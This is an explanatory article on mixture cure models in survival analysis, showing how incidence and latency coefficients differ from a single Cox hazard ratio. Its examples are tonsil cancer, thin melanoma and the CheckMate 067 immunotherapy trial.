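# How cure models separate whether an event occurs from when it occurs

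## Two questions in one survival curve

A cure model is a statistical model for the time until an event that some subjects never experience. The name comes from medicine, where the event is often the return of a disease and patients who never relapse count as cured. Applications listed in *Cure models in survival analysis* (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017) also include the time until an unemployed person finds a job, someone marries, a released prisoner is re-arrested or a bank goes bankrupt. Economists call these models split population models, and engineers call them limited-failure population models. A covariate, which is a measured feature of a subject, can affect both the probability that the event ever occurs and how soon it occurs in those who do have it. The most widely used cure model has a separate number for each effect.

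### Event times, censoring and the hazard

Data on event times are nearly always incomplete, because some patients have not relapsed when the study ends or they move away. If a patient was still well when observation stopped at month 40, the investigators know that she had no relapse in those 40 months but not what happened later. Statisticians call this censoring. Dropping censored patients would make relapse look more common than it is, and counting month 40 as the date of a relapse would be false, so the methods have to use the partial information as it is.

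The survival curve, S(t), is the probability that the event has not yet occurred by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The term "survival" is used for any event, so if the event is marriage, S(t) is the share still unmarried. The usual estimate is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which handles censoring by multiplying fractions. If ten patients are under observation when the first relapse occurs, the curve drops to 9/10. If two patients then leave the study, seven remain when the next relapse occurs, and the curve drops to 9/10 × 6/7, or about 0.77. The two who left are counted only while they were under observation.

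The hazard is the rate at which the event occurs at a given time among those who have not yet had it. With a hazard of 0.5 a year, about ten of every thousand subjects who have not had the event will have it in the coming week. A constant hazard λ produces the exponential curve S(t) = exp(−λt).

The standard regression for such data is the Cox model, introduced in 1972. It sets a subject's hazard at λ₀(t)·exp(βz), where z is the covariate, β is its coefficient and λ₀(t) is a baseline hazard of any shape. The hazard ratio, exp(β), is the hazard in one group divided by the hazard in another. A ratio of 2 means that the event occurs at twice the rate in the first group, in the first month and in the tenth year. The assumption that this ratio stays constant over time is called proportional hazards, and it allows one number to summarize the whole comparison.

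Survival analysis usually also assumes that every subject would eventually have the event if follow-up were complete, as Sy and Taylor (2000) point out in *Estimation in a Cox Proportional Hazards Cure Model*. This is implausible for many diseases. Amico and Van Keilegom use data on 286 women with breast cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes, where the event is a distant metastasis. The survival curve falls, levels off at around 60% and then stays flat for about 2,770 days. The plateau suggests that about 60% of these women will never have a distant metastasis, but this interpretation holds only if follow-up was long enough to include the late cases.

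### The mixture cure model

*Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Boag in 1949. Boag had collected records from cancer centres in England and noticed that the survival times of patients who died of the disease fitted a log-normal distribution fairly well (the logarithms of the times formed a bell curve). He argued that a sample of patients treated early would look different ten years on, because it would also include a large group still alive and free of symptoms. He therefore fitted a log-normal distribution plus a permanently cured share to data on 121 women with breast cancer. Maller and colleagues estimate that share at 0.30 from the Kaplan–Meier curve, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.48.

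In the notation that Amico and Van Keilegom use, the model is

S(t | x, z) = 1 − p(x) + p(x)·S_u(t | z).

Here p(x) is the probability that a subject with covariates x will ever have the event, and S_u(t | z) is the survival curve of the subjects who will have it (u stands for uncured). The subjects who have not had the event by time t are the share 1 − p who never will and those among the share p who will have it later. As time passes, S_u falls to zero and the overall survival curve levels off at a plateau of height 1 − p, which is the cure fraction.

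Sy and Taylor call p the incidence, "whether the event can occur", and S_u the latency, when it will occur given that it can. The covariate lists x and z may be identical, overlap or have nothing in common.

We cannot directly observe whether a censored subject is cured. Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate this with 300 simulated subjects, of whom 32% are cured and 40% are censored. The 8% who are censored but not cured would have had the event with longer follow-up, but in the data they look just like the cured. For this reason, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, treat the model as a description of proportions in a population and advise against using it to classify individuals. Nobody is literally cured of death, so when death is the event, they interpret the cure fraction as the share of patients whose hazard becomes negligible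 after long enough follow-up.

Boag's version had no covariates at all. Neither had that of Berkson and Gage in 1952, who replaced the log-normal with an exponential curve. Farewell let covariates into the incidence in 1977 and into both parts in 1982, with a Weibull distribution for the latency, that is, a curve whose hazard may rise or fall steadily over time. Kuk and Chen then put a Cox model in place of the Weibull in 1992, which freed the analyst from choosing a shape for the baseline. The result is the form that most later work starts from. The incidence follows a logistic regression,

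p(x) = exp(γ₀ + γ₁x) / (1 + exp(γ₀ + γ₁x)),

and the latency follows proportional hazards,

S_u(t | z) = S₀(t)^exp(βz),

where S₀ is the baseline curve of those who will have the event. An iterative algorithm estimates both parts together.

### What one coefficient in each part means

Raising x by one unit multiplies the odds of ever having the event by exp(γ₁), where γ₁ is the incidence coefficient. The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5. Raising z by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(β), where β is the latency coefficient, but only among subjects who will eventually have the event.

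In the breast cancer data, for example, age is associated with whether a metastasis ever occurs, and oestrogen-receptor status with when it occurs. Age has an incidence coefficient of −0.0382 per year, and exp(−0.0382) is 0.96, so each additional year of age lowers the odds of ever having a metastasis by about 4%. Oestrogen-receptor status, which records whether the tumour carries receptors for the hormone, has a latency coefficient of −1.0365. Among women who eventually have a metastasis, those with receptor-positive tumours therefore have a hazard 2.82 times lower, so their metastases tend to come later. Age had no significant effect on timing, and receptor status had none on incidence, but with only 107 observed metastases, this is weak evidence that those effects are absent.

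It is easy to misread the logistic part. Amico and Van Keilegom turn the coefficient for menopause, 0.7721, into the statement that a woman past menopause has 2.16 times "more chance" of being uncured. It is the odds that go up by 2.16. If a comparable woman before menopause had a 30% probability of metastasis, the model would put the older woman at 48%, which is 1.6 times as much. (The effect reached significance only at the 10% level.)

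Sy and Taylor warn that neither the latency coefficient nor the incidence coefficient can be interpreted as in an ordinary Cox model, even though exp(β) for latency looks like that model's hazard ratio. An ordinary hazard ratio compares everyone who is still free of the event, and the cured make up a growing share of that group as the uncured have the event and leave it. So even if the hazards are proportional among the uncured, they are generally not proportional in the whole population, and the survival curves of two groups can cross. The standard Cox model is the special case in which p equals 1 for everyone.

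Amico and Van Keilegom simulated what happens when an analyst ignores this. They generated 250 datasets of 300 subjects from a mixture cure model with two covariates and a cure fraction of 32%. The first covariate had a strong effect on the odds of the event (a coefficient of 2) and a mild one on its timing (0.5). The second had a coefficient of 0.5 for the odds and 1 for the timing. An ordinary Cox model overestimated the first covariate's effect on timing and underestimated the second's, while the cure model's estimates of both were close to the true values. This is probably because a Cox model has only one coefficient per covariate, so that coefficient also reflects the covariate's effect on incidence.

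### Which group is sooner?

Take two invented groups, large enough that chance plays no part. In group A, 60% of the subjects will have the event at some time, and among them it arrives at a constant rate of 0.5 a year. In group B only 40% will ever have it, but among them the rate is 1.0 a year. The two survival curves are

S_A(t) = 0.4 + 0.6·exp(−0.5t) and S_B(t) = 0.6 + 0.4·exp(−t).

The covariate is group membership, coded 0 for A and 1 for B. The odds of the event are 1.5 in A and 0.67 in B, so the odds ratio is 0.44 and the incidence coefficient is −0.81, which means the event is less likely in B. Among those who will have the event, the hazard ratio is 2 and the latency coefficient is +0.69, so the event tends to happen sooner in B.

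At first, a larger share of B has had the event, because B's events come faster. A overtakes B later because a larger share of A eventually has the event. The curves cross when the two shares are equal, at 0.6·(1 − exp(−0.5t)) = 0.4·(1 − exp(−t)). If u = exp(−0.5t), the right-hand side is 0.4·(1 − u)(1 + u), and dividing both sides by 0.4·(1 − u) gives 1.5 = 1 + u. So u is 0.5 and t is 2·ln 2, or about 1.39 years. By then, 30% of each group has had the event.

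Two medians are in common use, and they differ for these groups. The conditional median is the time by which half of those who will ever have the event have had it. It is ln 2 / 0.5 = 1.39 years for A and ln 2 / 1.0 = 0.69 years for B. A's value equals the crossing time only by a coincidence of the chosen numbers. The unconditional median is the time by which half of the whole group has had the event. For A, solving 0.6·(1 − exp(−0.5t)) = 0.5 gives t = 2·ln 6 = 3.58 years. B has no unconditional median, because the share who have had the event never exceeds 40%.

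| Summary | Group A | Group B | Which looks sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the event after 6 months | 13% | 16% | B |
| Share after 1 year | 24% | 25% | B, barely |
| Share after 1.39 years | 30% | 30% | Neither |
| Share after 5 years | 55% | 40% | A |
| Share that ever has the event | 60% | 40% | A |
| Conditional median | 1.39 years | 0.69 years | B |
| Unconditional median | 3.58 years | None | A |

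All of these rows are correct. Which group is sooner depends on whether the comparison includes subjects who never have the event and, for the shares, on the date chosen. Judged only by the conditional medians, which exclude those subjects, B is twice as fast. The unconditional medians include them, and on that measure half of group A eventually has the event, while group B never reaches half.

A single hazard ratio does not separate the two questions either. With cured subjects included, the hazard in group B starts at 1.33 times the hazard in group A, equals it after about 0.64 years, and is only 0.47 times as high by year two. A Cox model fitted to such data would return some average of these ratios that would depend on how long the study ran.

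### Signs and names

Some papers model the probability of having the event, and others model the probability of being cured. Switching from one to the other flips the sign of every incidence coefficient, so B's coefficient of −0.81 in the example would become +0.81. A reader who missed the switch would combine this with the latency coefficient of +0.69 and conclude that the event is both more likely and happens sooner in B, when it is actually less likely there.

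The notation does not always make clear which outcome a positive coefficient favors. Musta, Patilea and Van Keilegom (2022), in *A 2-step estimation procedure for semiparametric mixture cure models*, write the survival formula with the cure probability, π₀(x), but define it as one minus a logistic function, so a positive coefficient still means the event is more likely. Sanyal (2026), in *Competing-Risk Cure Models*, also uses π for the cure probability but calls it the "incidence component", although Sy and Taylor use "incidence" for its complement, the probability that the event occurs. It is safest to check which outcome the logistic formula describes before interpreting a coefficient's sign.

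"Cumulative incidence" is different from incidence. Sanyal defines the cumulative incidence function as the probability of having had a particular type of event by a given time, when another event, such as death from a different cause, may come first and rule it out. It grows with time: in group A, which has no competing events, the cumulative incidence is 24% after one year and 38% after two, while the incidence is 60% throughout. An analyst who treats competing events as ordinary censoring in a Kaplan–Meier curve can overestimate the cumulative incidence, because this means treating people who can no longer have the event as if they still could.

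### A cure model with one dial

Some cure models do not use separate coefficients for the two questions. In the promotion time model, which *A parametric mixture cure rate model with competing risks* (2026) attributes to Yakovlev and Tsodikov in 1996, the survival curve is S(t) = exp(−θF(t)), where F(t) rises from 0 to 1 and the covariates usually enter through θ alone. The cure fraction is exp(−θ), so a larger θ makes the event more likely, but it also makes the event happen sooner among those who have it. Half of the events have happened once F reaches 0.44 if the incidence is 0.4, and once F reaches 0.39 if the incidence is 0.6. With a common F, no two values of θ could reproduce groups A and B, because the group with more events would also have to have them sooner.

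## Tonsil cancer and thin melanoma: effects that a single hazard ratio hides

Radiotherapy for tonsil cancer either kills every tumour cell at the original site, so the tumour cannot grow back there, or leaves some cells alive, which multiply until the tumour is large enough to detect again. Sy and Taylor applied their cure model to this disease partly because the biology suggests that whether a tumour returns and when it returns have different causes.

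The tonsil cancer data cover 672 patients treated at nine institutions between 1976 and 1985. The event is recurrence at the original site, which 206 patients had. Most recurrences came early, and the Kaplan–Meier curve is nearly level after about three years. The last three recurrences came at 4.9, 5.1 and 8.2 years. The longest follow-up was 14.5 years, and 89 of the 466 censored patients were still under observation after the last recurrence.

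Six covariates entered both parts of the model: tumour stage (T1 to T4, from least to most advanced), whether the cancer had reached lymph nodes in the neck, total radiation dose, treatment duration, sex and age. Sy and Taylor expected stage, node status and the two treatment variables to matter mainly for incidence, because incidence depends on whether the radiation kills all the cancer cells. They expected age, if it mattered, to affect latency, because the time to recurrence depends on how fast the surviving cells grow, which may vary with patient characteristics such as age. Sy and Taylor give these expectations before the results, which is weaker than registering a prediction but better than offering an explanation only afterwards.

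The table gives the coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. A coefficient more than about twice its standard error is significant at the 5% level.

| Covariate | Incidence | Latency | Ordinary Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage T2, against T1 | 0.852 (0.357) | −0.625 (0.365) | 0.572 (0.309) |
| Stage T3, against T1 | 1.655 (0.345) | −0.108 (0.352) | 1.365 (0.295) |
| Stage T4, against T1 | 2.198 (0.430) | 0.385 (0.383) | 1.857 (0.329) |
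| Cancer in neck nodes | 0.355 (0.204) | 0.339 (0.188) | 0.369 (0.148) |
| Total dose, per gray | −0.077 (0.018) | −0.005 (0.014) | −0.049 (0.011) |
| Treatment duration, per 10 days | 0.463 (0.127) | −0.007 (0.078) | 0.281 (0.071) |
| Male sex | 0.116 (0.215) | 0.065 (0.198) | 0.099 (0.154) |
| Age, per 10 years | 0.134 (0.097) | −0.303 (0.097) | 0.032 (0.065) |

### How the effect of age disappears

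When tumours recur, they tend to come back later in older patients, but the ordinary Cox model doesn't show this. It gives age a hazard ratio of 1.03 per decade (95% confidence interval roughly 0.91 to 1.17), which most analysts would report as no difference. The cure model estimates two separate effects. Each extra decade multiplies the odds of recurrence by 1.14, which could easily be chance (interval about 0.95 to 1.38). Among patients who will have a recurrence, each decade multiplies the hazard by 0.74, and this estimate is more than three standard errors from no effect.

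If 30% of a group of patients will relapse, which is close to the share in the data, the fitted coefficients imply that 33% of patients who are ten years older but otherwise the same will relapse, but more slowly. When half of the younger group's recurrences have happened, 15% of the younger patients and 13% of the older ones have relapsed. When nine-tenths have happened, both groups are at about 27%, and after that a larger share of the older group has relapsed.

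The hazard ratio between the two whole groups, including cured patients, changes over time. It starts at 0.81, reaches 1 when about 60% of the younger group's recurrences have happened, and is close to 1.5 when 90% have. A Cox model estimates one constant ratio for the whole period. The changing ratio, averaged on the log scale over the younger group's recurrences, is about 1.04, close to the 1.03 that Sy and Taylor obtained from their Cox model.

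Even if the uncertain rise in the odds were not real and age had no effect on incidence, the same calculation would give an average of about 0.93, only about one standard error from no effect in this sample. A delay alone largely cancels out when follow-up is long, because the recurrences missing from the older group in the early years happen later.

The two coefficients for node status, 0.355 and 0.339, are about as large as the delay for age, and neither is significant at the 5% level. But the two effects are in the same direction, since patients with cancer in the neck nodes relapse more often and sooner. The Cox coefficient of 0.369 is therefore two and a half times its standard error. A single hazard ratio can be better at detecting a covariate that makes the event both more likely and earlier, but it can miss a covariate whose two effects are opposed.

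An analyst using ordinary checks might not have noticed the problem with age. For most of the covariates, Sy and Taylor plotted transformed survival curves that should be parallel if hazards are proportional. The curves were roughly parallel, so a standard Cox model would have looked reasonable. The result for age also changed little when they modelled the baseline differently, with a latency coefficient of −0.303 using the Cox form and −0.323 using a Weibull distribution.

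### Dose, duration and stage

Radiation dose and treatment duration have strong effects on incidence and no visible effect on latency. Each additional gray (the unit of absorbed dose) lowers the odds of recurrence by about 7%, and each additional ten days of treatment raises them by 59%. Both coefficients are also significant in the ordinary Cox model, with the same signs. But a doctor could not tell from its hazard ratio of 0.95 per gray whether a higher dose prevents recurrences or only postpones them. The cure model's coefficients suggest that a higher dose prevents them.

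This fits the explanation that Withers, Peters and colleagues gave in *Local control of carcinoma of the tonsil by radiation therapy* (1995), the clinical study behind the data. They presumed that tumour cells which survive the first weeks of radiation start to multiply faster, so a longer course leaves more of them to kill. They estimated that each extra day of treatment requires another 0.5 to 0.7 gray to keep the probability of controlling the tumour constant. In the cure model, an extra day raises the log-odds of recurrence by 0.0463 and an extra gray lowers them by 0.077, so about 0.6 gray offsets one day. This rough check is not independent evidence, because the two analyses use practically the same patients, but it does show that the incidence part recovers what radiation specialists had already found without a latency part.

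The lack of an effect on timing is less certain than the zeros in the table suggest. For ten extra gray, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio among patients who relapse runs from about 0.72 to 1.25, which is consistent with a delay as large as the one associated with a decade of age.

Stage affects both incidence and latency. Compared with T1 tumours, the odds of recurrence are 2.3 times as high for T2, 5.2 times for T3 and 9 times for T4. Among patients who relapse, the hazard relative to T1 is 0.54 for T2, 0.90 for T3 and 1.47 for T4. None of these latency coefficients is significant by itself, but a joint test of stage on latency is (p < 0.01), probably because T2 and T4 are so far apart. The hazard ratios in the ordinary Cox model rise steadily, from 1.8 to 3.9 to 6.4, and don't show the uneven effect on timing. Sy and Taylor had expected stage to matter mainly for incidence and gave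 no reason in advance for an uneven effect on timing, so the timing result deserves less confidence than the one for age.

### How the fit treats censored patients

The likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data as a function of the unknown coefficients, has one kind of term for patients with a recurrence and another for censored patients, who may or may not be cured. If patient i had a recurrence at time t, the term is

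p_i · f_u(t),

the probability that she belongs to the group who will relapse, times the density of relapse times in that group at t. If observation ended at time t without a recurrence, the term is simply the mixture model's survival curve at t, (1 − p_i) + p_i · S_u(t).

Sy and Taylor explain that the baseline curve has to stay in the cure model's calculation because it carries information about the incidence coefficients. An ordinary Cox analysis can estimate the hazard ratios without it. Someone who has gone six years without a relapse is probably cured if relapses usually come within three years, but not if they usually take ten. Sy and Taylor therefore estimate the curve and all the coefficients together with the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the missing information and fitting the model as if the guess were data.

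The algorithm starts from provisional coefficients and a provisional baseline curve. In the expectation step, it computes for each censored patient the probability that she will still relapse:

w_i = p_i · S_u(t) / (1 − p_i + p_i · S_u(t)).

Patients with an observed relapse have a weight of 1. A censored patient's weight is lower the longer she stayed well before leaving the study, and the remainder, up to 1, counts as cured. For example, if her covariates imply a 30% probability of ever relapsing, her weight is 0.28 if she left when 90% of eventual relapses were still to come, 0.18 if half were, and 0.04 if only a tenth were.

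The maximization step then fits two regressions with these weights. In the logistic regression for incidence, a patient with a weight of 0.18 counts as 0.18 of a recurrence and 0.82 of a cure. In the Cox regression for latency, she counts as 0.18 of a person at risk throughout her follow-up. The new coefficients and baseline curve give new weights, and the two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

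The two regressions affect each other only through the weights. This makes the method vulnerable, because an error in the late part of the latency curve changes the weights and therefore the incidence. Sy and Taylor found that the likelihood rose at every iteration and that different starting values led to the same answer. But *Practical application of cure mixture model for long-term censored survivor data*, an analysis of a trial in major depression, warns that the algorithm easily fails to converge when the starting values are poorly chosen.

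### Closing the end of the latency curve

If the latency curve can take any shape, it may still be above zero at the last observed recurrence, meaning that some patients would relapse later. The censored data then fit almost equally well with many cured patients and few late relapses or with few cured patients and many late relapses. In Sy and Taylor's experience, the likelihood surface can be badly behaved in this situation, especially for the incidence coefficients.

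Their remedy is the zero-tail constraint, which Taylor had proposed in 1995 for a simpler model. It sets the latency curve to zero at the last observed event, so the algorithm gives a weight of zero to everyone censored after that event. In the tonsil data, the constraint classifies the 89 patients censored after 8.2 years as cured and leaves the other 377 censored patients with fractional weights.

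Sy and Taylor admit that this alters the model. It amounts to assuming a latest possible time for a recurrence and estimating it by the last one in the data. They consider this acceptable because they would use a cure model only where follow-up goes well beyond the period in which most events occur. For the tonsil data, the estimates without the constraint were very similar. But a single late event can still have a large influence because it determines where the curve has to end. The fitted curve for patients aged 80 has a big jump at 8.2 years, which becomes much smaller without that one recurrence.

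They also tested the method on simulated samples of 50 or 100 subjects. When censoring was heavy, the Cox-based cure model with the constraint generally did better than a Weibull cure model, even though the Weibull form was correct for the simulated data. However, the estimated standard errors were too small under heavy censoring, and the latency coefficient became unstable when few subjects had the event. More than 90% of the patients in the next example had no recurrence.

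### Thin melanoma

Melanomas no more than 1 mm thick seldom return after treatment. Webb, Ma and Lô (2022), in *Penalized likelihood estimation of a mixture cure Cox model*, studied 2,968 patients in the Melanoma Institute Australia database who were diagnosed with these thin melanomas between 1992 and 2014. About 199 of them (6.69%) had a recurrence. El Sharouni, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of Nomograms to Predict Local, Regional, and Distant Recurrence*, report a median follow-up of 12.0 years for an Australian cohort of the same size, apparently the same patients.

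The exact date of a recurrence is usually unknown because doctors find it at a check-up and can tell only that it began some time after the previous visit. Statisticians call this interval censoring. For some patients, the records show only that melanoma had recurred or caused their death by the last contact. Webb and colleagues wrote a likelihood that covers these cases and maximized it directly rather than with the EM algorithm, using a penalty to keep the baseline hazard smooth.

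They started with six covariates in both parts: thickness above 0.8 mm, ulceration (broken skin over the tumour), mitoses (dividing cells in the tumour sample), sex, age of 50 or over, and body site (with the arm as the reference). They then removed covariates from each part step by step until all the remaining ones were significant at the 5% level. They fitted an ordinary Cox model in the same way.

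Webb and colleagues also fitted a cure model with a second software package, *GORCure* (Zhou, Zhang and Lu, 2017), which provides an EM algorithm for a broader family of cure models that includes the logistic-plus-Cox form as a special case. They used that special case, so both programs fitted the same kind of model to the same patients. The table gives hazard ratios for the Cox model and for latency, and odds ratios for incidence. A dash means that the selection procedure removed the covariate.

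| Covariate | Cox model | Incidence, Webb and colleagues | Latency, Webb and colleagues | Incidence, GORCure | Latency, GORCure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness above 0.8 mm | 1.59 | 1.98 | – | – | 2.24 |
| Mitoses | 2.25 | 2.86 | – | – | 3.29 |
| Ulceration | 2.38 | – | 2.38 | 3.01 | – |
| Trunk | 1.89 | – | 2.46 | 1.93 | – |
| Head and neck | 2.13 | – | 2.80 | – | 2.92 |
| Leg | – | 0.28 | 4.98 | – | – |
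| Male sex | – | 7.57 | 0.15 | – | – |

In Webb and colleagues' own fit, thickness and mitoses raise the odds that a melanoma ever returns but have no significant effect on how soon it returns in patients who relapse. Their hazard ratios in the ordinary Cox model would then reflect incidence alone, as with radiation dose in the tonsil data.

Sex is absent from the Cox model but has very large effects in both parts of the cure model. The odds of recurrence are 7.57 times as high for men as for women (95% interval 3.76 to 15.22), while the hazard among those who relapse is 0.15 times as high (0.09 to 0.28). Webb and colleagues point out that these results do not contradict each other, because the latency coefficient compares only men and women who will have a recurrence. They add that *A penalized likelihood approach for mixture cure models* (Corbière, Commenges and colleagues, 2009) reports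 opposite signs in the two parts for some covariates in tonsil tumour data.

The pattern resembles that for age in the tonsil study but is much more extreme. When an event is rare, an odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities, so at the start of follow-up the hazard of all men relative to all women is roughly 7.57 × 0.15, or 1.1. Similarly, the odds ratio of 0.28 and hazard ratio of 4.98 for the leg multiply to 1.4, and the leg is also missing from the Cox model.

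### Two programs, two splits

The two cure-model fits share only one effect, that of a head or neck tumour on latency. Thickness and mitoses are in the incidence part of Webb and colleagues' fit but the latency part of the GORCure fit, while ulceration and a tumour on the trunk are in the latency part of Webb and colleagues' fit but the incidence part of the GORCure fit. For a patient with a tumour thicker than 0.8 mm, Webb and colleagues' fit therefore implies that recurrence is more likely, whereas the GORCure fit implies that it is no more likely but would come sooner if it did occur.

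The three analyses agree on which tumours are dangerous. The five covariates that remain in the Cox model are the same five in the GORCure fit, and Webb and colleagues' fit includes all five. All of them raise the risk, whether through incidence or latency. So there is reasonable evidence that these features matter, but much weaker evidence about how each one works. Separating incidence from latency may not be necessary for sorting patients into high and low risk. El Sharouni and colleagues developed ordinary Cox models on 25,930 Dutch patients and tested them on the Australian cohort, where the models' C-statistic was 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the type of recurrence (0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking).

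Webb and colleagues have some reason to prefer their own program to GORCure. In simulated data with known coefficients, GORCure underestimated the intercept in the incidence part by about 0.5 in every setting. With a true intercept of −0.5, this lowers the estimated probability of the event for a subject with all covariates at zero from 38% to about 27%, and so overstates the cure fraction. GORCure did worst when 60% of the subjects were cured and no event time was known exactly. In that setting, with 1,000 subjects, it underestimated a true latency coefficient of 1 by 0.69 on average, while their method was off by 0.01. The melanoma data resemble this setting because the recurrence times are known only as intervals.

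The simulations tested neither program under the conditions of the melanoma data. Their largest cure fraction was about 60%, whereas 93% of the melanoma patients had no recurrence. Oddly, GORCure's error in the intercept was also almost the same for true values of 1.5 and −0.5 and for samples of 200 and 1,000. The programs might define their terms differently, in which case the error wouldn't reflect poor estimation. At least one GORCure figure for the melanoma data must be a misprint, because the confidence interval for ulceration, 2.34 to 3.88, implies a p-value far below the reported 0.015.

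Stepwise selection probably makes the two fits look more opposed than they are. If thickness is associated with recurrence but the data barely show whether it acts through incidence or latency, both coefficients may be borderline in the full model. When the procedure drops one, the other absorbs its effect and becomes clearly significant. A small numerical difference between programs can change which one is dropped first, so the final table shows a strong effect in one part and no estimate in the other. Sy and Taylor kept every covariate in both parts and reported all the standard errors, so readers can see how uncertain the estimates in each part are. Comparing the full melanoma models before selection would be a fairer test of the two programs.

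The follow-up is also less conclusive than for tonsil cancer. Webb and colleagues inferred a cure fraction mainly from the large share of patients without a recurrence, but heavy censoring alone does not show that anyone is cured. In their fit, the hazard among patients who will relapse drops quickly for three or four years and then declines slowly, with no clear end to the recurrences. They require the baseline hazard to be smooth and non-negative but do not force the latency curve to reach zero by the last event. The number of censored patients counted as cured therefore depends on a part of the curve with few events.

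Among patients who will relapse, the hazard ratio for men is 0.15, so when half of the women have relapsed, only about 10% of the men have. When 95% of the women have relapsed, still only 36% of the men have. The high odds of recurrence for men therefore depend largely on very late relapses, many of which would probably occur after the end of observation. If the model's split between whether and when patients relapse is right, longer follow-up of the same cohort should find men relapsing long after recurrences among women have become rare.

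## Immunotherapy for melanoma: what a hazard ratio mixes together

In the tonsil data, the hazard ratio for age drifted from 0.81 to about 1.5. The mixture model gives an exact formula for this drift, which splits an observed hazard ratio into a part due to timing and a part due to incidence.

### The merged hazard

The hazard at time t is the density of events at t divided by the share of subjects who are still event-free. In a mixture cure model only the uncured have events, so the density is p·f_u(t). The denominator, 1 − p + p·S_u(t), includes the cured as well. Among the uncured alone, f_u(t) equals h_u(t)·S_u(t), where h_u is their hazard. Substituting this gives

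h(t) = w(t)·h_u(t), with w(t) = p·S_u(t) / (1 − p + p·S_u(t)).

The factor w(t) is the share of those still event-free at time t who will yet have the event. It is the same expression as the weight that Sy and Taylor's algorithm gives to a patient censored at t. It starts at p and falls towards zero as the uncured have their events. For two groups, the observed hazard ratio is therefore a product:

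h_B / h_A = (h_uB / h_uA) × (w_B / w_A).

If hazards are proportional among the uncured, the first factor is constant and equals exp(β), the latency hazard ratio. The second factor changes over time. In the opening example, the uncured in group B have their events at twice the rate of the uncured in group A throughout.

| Time | Share who will yet have the event, A | Same share, B | Ratio of shares | Observed hazard ratio, B over A |
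|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.64 years | 52% | 26% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.39 years | 43% | 14% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 years | 36% | 8% | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 5 years | 11% | 0.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

By year five, B's hazard looks like less than a tenth of A's because almost no uncured subjects are left in B. Each one who remains still faces double the rate of an uncured subject in A.

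The second factor changes over time even when the timing of events is the same in both groups. In that case it starts at the ratio of the two incidences and ends at the ratio of the corresponding odds, so the hazard ratio changes too.

### CheckMate 067

Ipilimumab and nivolumab are immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* reports on CheckMate 067, a trial in 945 patients with previously untreated, inoperable stage III or IV melanoma. Investigators randomly assigned 314 patients to both drugs, 316 to nivolumab alone and 315 to ipilimumab alone.

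Hodi and colleagues published the four-year results in 2018. The review *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients* reports hazard ratios for death, relative to ipilimumab, of 0.54 for the combination and 0.65 for nivolumab. Median survival was 19.9 months with ipilimumab and 36.9 months with nivolumab, and more than half of the patients on the combination were still alive at four years.

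Tai, Wang and Wells (2024), in *Estimand-based Inference in Presence of Long-Term Survivors*, digitized the published survival curves and separated the two effects. They first took the height of each curve at its last death as the cure fraction. Because four years may be too short for the curves to reach a true plateau, they also used an estimator by Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, which uses the way each curve is flattening to estimate how much further it will fall. The last column of the table adds the ten-year survival reported by CURE (2024).

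| Arm | Alive at 4 years | Hazard ratio for death | Cure fraction, end of curve | Cure fraction, extrapolated | Alive at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | 53% | 0.54 | 51.6% | 48.1% | 43% |
| Nivolumab | 46% | 0.65 | 45.2% | 42.1% | 37% |
| Ipilimumab | 30% | – | 27.2% | 19.9% | 19% |

By the first method, the cure fraction is 24.4 percentage points higher with the combination than with ipilimumab alone (95% interval 16.4 to 32.3). With nivolumab alone, it is 18.0 points higher than with ipilimumab (10.1 to 26.0).

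To compare timing, Tai and colleagues subtracted the cure fraction from each curve and rescaled the rest to run from 1 to 0, which gives an estimate of S_u. The combination's advantage disappeared, and its uncured patients had "similar or slightly shorter survival times" compared with uncured patients on ipilimumab. Nivolumab alone also showed roughly equal timing, with a hint of shorter survival. They give no p-value for either difference, so equal timing is the safer reading.

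The merged-hazard formula gives a rough check on this. If the uncured die at the same pace in every arm, the first factor is 1, and the hazard ratio of the combination to ipilimumab starts at 0.484/0.728, or 0.66, and falls to 0.35 as the uncured die. Its average over the deaths, on the log scale, is about 0.53. The same calculation for nivolumab alone gives about 0.64. These averages nearly match the published 0.54 and 0.65, so the difference in cure fractions could produce both hazard ratios even if neither treatment delayed deaths among the uncured. With the extrapolated cure fractions, the averages are closer to 0.5 and 0.6, so the uncured could have died slightly faster on nivolumab.

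A drug that cured nobody but lowered everyone's death rate by 46% would also have a hazard ratio of 0.54, although the difference between the two drugs would probably matter to most patients.

### How much harm a higher cure fraction could mask

Tai and colleagues argue that a large gain in cures can conceal a worse result for everyone else. Their measure, τ, imagines drawing one patient at random from each arm. It is the probability that the patient on the older treatment dies first, minus the probability that the patient on the newer one does. A second version, τ_a, draws only from the uncured. Over unlimited follow-up, their formula simplifies to

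τ = (difference in cure fractions) + p₀·p₁·τ_a,

where p₀ and p₁ are the incidences of death in the two arms. For the combination against ipilimumab this is 0.244 + 0.35·τ_a. The total stays positive unless τ_a is below about −0.69. In other words, the combination would still come out ahead overall if its patient died first in up to 85% of uncured pairs. The actual estimate is nowhere near that, but the overall comparison could not have ruled it out.

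The uncured patients in the two arms also differ, since the combination presumably cures some people whom ipilimumab would not. Event times could therefore differ between the two uncured groups even if the combination did not change the timing for anyone it failed to cure.

### What longer follow-up changed

Four years was too early to read the cure fractions directly from the survival curves, because survival fell by about eight percentage points in every arm between years four and ten. The extrapolated estimates were closer to the ten-year figures, and the one for ipilimumab was nearly exact. Some of the later deaths were not from melanoma. The 2026 review *Cancer survivorship in malignant melanoma* puts ten-year survival at 52% for the combination and 44% for nivolumab when only deaths from melanoma are counted.

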